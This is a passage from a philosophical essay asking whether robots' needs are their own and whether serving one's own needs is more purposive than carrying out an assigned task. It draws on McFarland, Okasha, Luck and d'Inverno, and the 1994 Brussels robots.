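McFarland thought, understandably, that an accountable robot's own values would have to rest on some fixed ones. If the watchman that sprayed the cleaner learns from her complaint to be less aggressive, it must already count complaints as bad. If it later learns to ignore complaints, it must have some other reason to consider this an improvement. Eventually, it seems, the reasons must end in a value that the robot cannot question.

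A robot with a simple design might still overturn the values it started with, as Dennett thought possible. Suppose the watchman has three values: keeping intruders out, keeping its battery charged and avoiding complaints. Once a month it checks whether one of them has repeatedly got in the way of the other two, and if so, gives that one less weight. After a month of chasing and spraying cleaners, it has had many complaints and often run low on energy, so it gives less weight to keeping intruders out. A year later, a new manager complains whenever it patrols and whenever it charges, so it gives less weight to avoiding complaints.

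Each change depends on values that stay fixed while the robot makes it, but no value is permanently fixed. McFarland was right that learning needs a standard, but it doesn't follow that the same standard must guide everything the robot learns. He could object that the monthly check is itself fixed. It is in this design, but a program can also rewrite its own procedures. The example also shows the risk that Dennett acknowledged. After enough bad months, the watchman might no longer care about intruders, and then nobody would buy it.

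A value is not the same as a need. A hunger striker can decide that a cause matters more than eating, but her body still needs food. Similarly, a robot that could rewrite its own program might set its energy debt permanently to zero. It would then treat an empty battery as unimportant, but it would still stop when the battery ran out. The ability to revise its values may therefore matter for whether a robot deserves blame, but it can't be a condition for having needs, because no animal can give up its need for food.

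### Origin, harm and revision

People who ask whether a robot's needs are its own may be asking where the needs came from, whether leaving them unmet harms the robot, or whether the robot can revise them. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others, as these examples show.

| System | Where the need came from | What happens if it goes unmet | What the system can revise |
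|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Cañamero's Nao | Programmers invented it | The program ends the run | How strongly it responds to what it sees, for a few seconds |
| Brussels robot, 1994 | Designers chose the battery and the response to it | The robot stops until someone recharges it | Nothing |
| Brussels robot with a work parameter | As above | As above | How much it works |
| Dairy cow | Natural selection and breeders | She weakens and dies | Where and when she looks for food |
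| Adult human | Natural selection | The person weakens and dies | Most aims, but not the need for food |

The robots all got their needs from people, so by Smithers's standard those needs were not their own. But the cow also got part of her appetite from people, so where the robots' needs came from is a poor reason for saying that they belonged to someone else.

The robots also couldn't revise much. The work parameter let them change how they responded to an energy shortage, but they still measured the result against a full battery. This is a good reason not to hold them accountable. It doesn't distinguish them from the cow, which can learn to use a different gate but can't decide that starving is acceptable.

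Harm separates them much more clearly. Unlike the Nao's thirst, running out of energy interrupted what a Brussels robot was doing. But the descriptions of the 1994 robots don't suggest that they lost anything a recharge would not restore. The loss might instead fall on people, such as an owner who loses a night's work or researchers who lose an afternoon.

Learning could change this without giving the robot a living body. Suppose a robot like Birk's spent weeks learning to avoid walls and find the charger, and stored what it learned in memory that an empty battery would erase. After a recharge, the robot would work again, but it would have to relearn these skills. The flat battery would have destroyed something that came from the robot's own history. Boden counts this towards the robot's autonomy, and Di Paolo might count it as part of an identity if the learned behaviour also kept itself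 going. The loss would still be much smaller than an animal's death, and it is debatable whether it would be bad for the robot or only for people who wanted a trained one. The designer could also prevent it by keeping a copy of the memory on another computer, which is impossible for an animal.

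## Is serving one's own needs more purposive than carrying out a set task?

Two robots could knock against the same lamp with exactly the same movements. One is a Brussels robot whose energy drain is high, and the other is following its owner's order to keep the arena dark. Watching the movements wouldn't reveal which robot was which, but changing the circumstances would. If the charger had plenty of energy, the Brussels robot would soon stop responding to the lamps, while the other would carry on. If the owner cancelled the order, only the robot following it would stop.

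Many people would call the Brussels robot more purposive because it works for itself. Whether they are right depends on what makes behaviour more purposive, which biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have judged in several ways.

### Reaching an end and representing one

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes how the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr sorted processes that seem to have a purpose. A teleomatic process reaches its end automatically through physical law, as when a hot kettle cools to room temperature. An evolved program guides a teleonomic process to its endpoint, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which an animal mentally represents its goal and acts to reach it. He thought many mammals and birds could do this.

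Mayr could explain how an end guides behaviour without letting the future cause the past, because the program exists before the process begins. Okasha objects that a genome is not much like a program, since what genes do depends heavily on their surroundings. A robot literally has a program, so in that respect Mayr's account may fit robots better than salmon. But Mayr also expected the program to contain the goal, and the Brussels program had no instruction to reach the charger. The robot reached it because its behaviour systems interacted with a lamp and the walls of the station.

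McFarland's scale deals with this difficulty directly. As Man Without Qualities summarises it, he distinguishes three kinds of system:

- a goal-achieving system can change its behaviour, for example by stopping, once it has reached a goal;
- a goal-seeking system works towards a goal because of its design, without representing the goal;
- a goal-directed system has a representation of the goal, which informs its behaviour.

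A goal-achieving robot might drive at random on a dark floor and switch off its motors when a sensor underneath detects a white patch. It has to recognise the patch but needs no way to find it. If it missed the patch by a few centimetres, it would drive on, and it might take a minute or an hour to reach it.

A goal-seeking robot might steer towards a lamp, as the Brussels robots did to find their charger. It would reach the lamp from almost anywhere the lamp was in view, and would turn back towards it if pushed aside. Once in the charger, the Brussels robots also behaved like a goal-achieving system, because the incoming current halted them. The same machine can therefore belong to more than one of McFarland's kinds, depending on which part of its behaviour we consider.

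A goal-directed robot might store "parcel in room 12" as its goal, compare this with where the parcel is, and choose steps that reduce the difference. If someone changed the stored number to 14, the robot would go to room 14, even though nothing in the building had moved. A Brussels robot heads for a lamp, so someone would have to move the lamp to send the robot somewhere else.

The robot must also use the stored number, as McFarland and Lanz argued in *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995). A room number that sat in the robot's memory but never affected its route would not make the robot goal-directed.

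Of McFarland's three kinds of robot, the goal-directed one isn't necessarily the best at reaching its goal. With a wrong map, it might never find room 12, while the robot that follows a lamp arrives every time. Philosophers therefore separate implicit from explicit goal-directedness. Behaviour is implicitly goal-directed if it converges on a result from different starting points and despite disturbances, and explicitly goal-directed if the system represents the result. An experimenter can measure the implicit kind without opening the robot, by starting it from many places, pushing it off course and counting how often it arrives.

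However, such an experiment can point to a surprising goal. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright thought the plankton benefited from a steady oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but either way the plankton respond to light and benefit from something else.

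The same is true of the Brussels robots. If someone had hung the blue lamp on the far wall, a robot with a low battery would have driven to the wall. The robot steered toward blue light, and it got energy only because the charger was under the lamp. Its need affected how strongly it turned, while the light determined where it went, so saying that the robot aimed to meet its need confuses these two effects.

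### Three meanings of "goal"

Okasha separates three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, and a Brussels robot fares differently in each.

One debate, which Mayr took part in, is about living processes that seem purposive, from the growth of an embryo to migration. An insect that flies towards a light counts as goal-directed in this debate, and a Brussels robot would too.

Researchers who study animal minds call behaviour goal-directed only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. They use the insect as a contrasting example. A Brussels robot steered towards light in much the same way as an insect, so its behaviour would not count as goal-directed by this standard either.

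The remaining context is evolutionary biology, where biologists often write as if an organism were an agent pursuing survival and reproduction. They might say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. They are describing what the behaviour is for and make no claim about the swallow's mind. Okasha argues that this way of writing is more than a figure of speech, because it works only if the organism's traits all serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

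His example of its absence is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, as the fluke's life cycle requires. The ant's foraging serves the ant but its climbing serves the fluke, so a biologist who looked for one goal behind both behaviors would misunderstand them.

A Brussels robot had considerable unity of purpose, since avoiding obstacles, approaching lights and stopping all helped keep it running. But a delivery robot can have just as much if its steering, charging and planning all serve its deliveries, so in this sense neither is more purposive.

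Okasha also takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people readily see intention where there is none. A robot that heads for its charger when its battery is low looks like a hungry animal, while a robot carrying a parcel looks like an appliance. This could explain why the first seems more purposive, even if nothing about the machines justified that impression. The impression may still be right, but this is a reason to look for other support for it.

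### Where goals come from

The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno provide such support by grading things according to where their goals come from. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, define three levels:

- an object has attributes and can perform actions;
- an agent is an object with a goal;
- an autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals.

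Luck and d'Inverno class a cup on a table as an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. They mean only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it possesses one. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is also an agent, and its goal can be implicit in its design.

They separate goals from motivations with the example of greed. Robbing a bank is a goal, because it describes a state of affairs to bring about. Greed describes no particular state of affairs, but it can give someone a reason to rob the bank. An autonomous agent has such motivations and chooses among the goals it knows. In a simplified notation, if *M* is its motivations, *G* its current goals and *N* a possible set of new ones, the agent calculates a number

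effect(*M*, *G*, *N*)

which measures how much achieving *N* would satisfy its motivations. It then adds the set with the largest effect to its goals.

Their robot fits tyres on a production line and has three motivations, called achievement, hunger and self-preservation. In an invented example, fitting the next tyre has an effect of 0.6 and recharging has an effect of 0.2, so the robot fits the tyre. A few hours later its battery is low and the effect of recharging has risen to 0.8, so it generates the goal of recharging. If it is about to overheat, self-preservation may lead it to pause instead.

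The tyre-fitting robot always has a reason to start, stop or switch tasks. A robot assigned a single delivery has a reason to act only until the parcel arrives, and then it waits for another order. If nobody came to work for a week, the tyre-fitting robot could still keep itself charged and cool, while the delivery robot would do nothing. Even a thermostat can start and stop, however. It is more demanding to give up some of one thing for another as circumstances change.

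Luck and d'Inverno have another argument for putting autonomous agents at the top. The cup gets its goal from a person, and an office junior may get hers from a manager, but this chain must end with an agent that generates goals without adopting them from another. If so, an assigned purpose derives from some other agent's purpose.

The argument shows that goals must start somewhere, but not that they start in a robot with a low battery. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, the motivation called achievement consists of fitting tyres to cars, which is the factory owner's task. The robot is merely an agent if a programmer lists "fit tyres" as a goal and leaves the list of motivations empty, but it is autonomous if the programmer lists "fit tyres" as a motivation. The difference is real in so far as a motivation can compete with hunger, but it doesn't make the robot any more the source of the task.

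*A General Theory of Intelligence*, which describes a reasoning system called NARS, calls a goal original if something imposes it on the system, and derivative if the system works it out from an original goal. Innate drives in animals and people count as original goals. A fox's hunger is therefore in the same class as a dispatcher's order to a delivery robot, while the fox's digging at a rabbit hole and the robot's taking the lift to the third floor are both derivative. On this classification, a robot that works out twenty steps towards an assigned delivery generates more goals than one that turns towards a blue light.

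A Brussels robot may not belong at Luck and d'Inverno's highest level either. It had two motivations, and their formal definition requires only a goal and a motivation. But their account of how goals arise also requires a store of known goals and a way to assess them, which the robot lacked. It therefore meets the definition but doesn't generate goals in the way that makes autonomy interesting to them.

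### An assigned goal can be more explicit

A delivery robot with an externally set task can meet McFarland's standard for goal-directed behaviour, because it stores the destination, plans a route and checks whether it has arrived. A Brussels robot, by contrast, was at most goal-seeking in how it found energy. A robot can therefore have motivational autonomy in the looser sense, where its internal state and perception determine what it does, without being goal-directed.

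A robot that is autonomous in the stricter sense evaluates the consequences of its options, but it may still have no goal in McFarland's sense. The night watchman could predict that one action would leave its battery at 8 per cent and the gate checked, while another would leave the battery at 30 per cent and the gate unchecked. It could then choose the better result without storing either as a target. Pursuing a represented goal is a separate ability, which an engineer could add.

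Two tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for animals show what the delivery robot can do that a Brussels robot couldn't. Okasha describes them with the example of a rat that presses a lever for food:

- if an experimenter makes the food undesirable, the rat should press less, otherwise its pressing is only a habit;
- if a different action now produces the food, the rat should be able to learn this.

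A Brussels robot passes a version of the first test, since blue light had no effect on it when its battery was full. It would fail the second, because if someone put the yellow light on the charger and the blue lights on the boxes, a robot with a low battery would drive at the boxes for as long as it could move. A delivery robot passes the first test if it stops when the dispatcher cancels the order, and the second if its program can detect that the lift no longer stops at the third floor and plan to use the stairs.

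Okasha thinks the second test is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. He would instead ask whether its behaviour is so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation is feasible. He admits that this test is vaguer, and it is also easy to misapply. *Portia* spiders, for example, take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appear to survey the ground first. But experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Inferring a plan from their detours would be a mistake, as would crediting a Brussels robot with a plan for parking.

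The two robots also differ in what counts as a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama argue that any explanation in terms of goals must allow for failure to reach them. If the delivery robot leaves the parcel in room 14, it has failed by the standard stored in its own memory, and it could detect and correct the mistake. A Brussels robot that follows a misplaced blue lamp to the far wall has steered perfectly and has failed only in relation to its energy supply.

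A flat battery stops a robot whatever its program contains. An assigned task has no such independent standard of failure. If the dispatcher forgot which room he meant and someone erased the robot's memory, there might be nothing left by which to judge the delivery a failure. This seems to me the best reason for saying that a need adds something an assigned goal lacks, even if the robot doesn't represent that need.

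McFarland himself would not have regarded goal-directedness as an obvious distinguishing feature. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate among scientists and philosophers edited by Alan Montefiore and Denis Noble, he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept at all. Okasha reports that McFarland even denied that human behaviour is goal-directed, and called the contrary belief a delusion produced by natural selection. Montefiore replied that we cannot explain the meaningful use of language without concepts such as goal-directedness.

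If McFarland was right about people in 1989, a ranking by goal-directedness would put a parcel robot with a stored room number above the people who sent the parcel. Few would accept this as a ranking of purposiveness. The ranking is less absurd if he was wrong, but it still measures only one of several abilities.

### Four machines

The comparison below includes a digital thermostat, a simple cleaning robot, a 1994 robot from Brussels and a robot that plans assigned deliveries. The cleaning robot has no map. It turns away from obstacles and steers to a beacon on its charger when its battery falls to 20 per cent. Staff change the delivery robot's battery, so it never has to maintain its own power supply.

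| | Thermostat | Cleaning robot | Brussels robot | Delivery planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Householder sets the temperature | Owner wants clean floors; battery needs charge | Battery needs charge; designers chose the response | Dispatcher assigns each delivery |
| Control over switching | None: it has one activity | Low: a fixed threshold | Moderate: two internal states that change gradually | None: it waits for the next order |
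| What failure costs the system | Nothing | It stops if it misses the charger | It stops if it misses the charger | Nothing |
| Flexibility of means | Very low: heating on or off | Moderate: many paths to one beacon | Moderate: many paths to each light | High: it plans new routes |
| Explicit representation | Target temperature | Battery threshold, but no goal of a clean floor | Energy debt and energy drain, but no goal | Destination, map and steps |

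One machine clearly outranks another if it does at least as well in every row and better in at least one. This is true of only two pairs. The delivery planner outranks the thermostat because it has more ways to reach its goal and represents more of what it is doing. The Brussels robot outranks the cleaning robot because it can trade off its activities gradually and equals the cleaning robot in every other row.

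Every other comparison is mixed. Even the thermostat scores higher than the Brussels robot in one row, since it stores a target temperature and compares the room's temperature with it. The delivery planner scores higher than the Brussels robot in flexibility and explicit representation, but lower in control over switching and in the consequences of failure. Ranking these two requires deciding how much each row matters, which can't be determined from the machines themselves.

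Some of these entries are open to dispute. One could argue that energy debt represents a goal because it implicitly refers to a full battery. One could also argue that a representation needs a person as its user, in which case neither the thermostat nor the planner has one. The second change would put the Brussels robot above the thermostat. Under either change, neither the robot nor the planner would rank above the other, because the planner would still have more flexible means but a late parcel would still not harm the planner.

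A different robot could do well in every row. Suppose the delivery robot had to find its own energy, and could postpone a parcel if it predicted the trip would leave it stranded. It would have the planner's map and destination, and would depend on its battery as the Brussels robot does. I would call it more purposive than either, even though it would still be carrying parcels for somebody else.

### Taking on someone else's task

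People often adopt tasks they did not invent. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) gives the example of Anne, who cannot lift a table alone and asks Bill to help. Bill may refuse. If he agrees, it is because helping serves some motivation of his own, and he may later stop if it no longer does.

Anne set the goal of moving the table, but this hardly makes Bill's behaviour less purposive than hers. He knows where the table has to go, adjusts his grip, warns her about the step and stops when they have put it down. He may even do more of the planning than she does. If behaviour were less purposive whenever someone else set the task, most paid work would be less purposive than getting something to eat.

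In another of Luck and d'Inverno's examples, Anne knocks Bill out and lays him against the door to keep out the draught. We can still say that Bill serves Anne's goal, much as the cup serves the goal of storing coffee. In both this example and the earlier one, the goal came from Anne and Bill's body did the work, but only in the earlier one did he have a reason of his own for doing it.

Passivity is only part of the difference. Okasha's infected ant actively climbs the grass and grips it firmly, but the climb serves the fluke and probably leads to the ant's death. The ant has no end of its own in carrying out the fluke's task.

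A working sheepdog is a less certain case than Bill. The shepherd decides where the flock should go, and the dog may work for food, for praise, or because it is eager to chase sheep. The dog has adopted the shepherd's task but need not share his purpose of getting the lambs to market, just as an employee can do a job well without caring about the company's profits.

Bill's case gives limited support to the view that serving one's own needs is more purposive. He helps only when it serves his motivations, but Luck and d'Inverno define motivation as any desire or preference that can lead to a goal. Bill may help because he is kind or because he owes Anne a favour, and neither is a need like hunger. He must have a reason of his own to help, which is a much broader condition than having a need of his own.

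Bill could even let Anne give the orders. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue in *Autonomy* that an agent can accept another's authority and remain autonomous if it does so because this serves its interests. People often defer to doctors and electricians for this reason.

A robot could meet a weak version of the condition. Suppose a delivery request always has a motivational effect of 0.5, while recharging has an effect of 0.1 when the battery is full and 0.7 when it is low. The robot would accept a delivery when its battery is full and decline one when it is low. By Luck and d'Inverno's rule, it adopts the task voluntarily when it accepts. But if its owner raised the effect of a delivery request to 1, the robot would never decline another, and it would have no basis for objecting to the change.

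The robots' work in Brussels served their own needs, but it was also a set task, because Steels's team had arranged the arena so that the robots would benefit from dimming the lamps. Unlike Bill, who could explain why he picked up his end of the table, a Brussels robot could not have explained why it dimmed a lamp.
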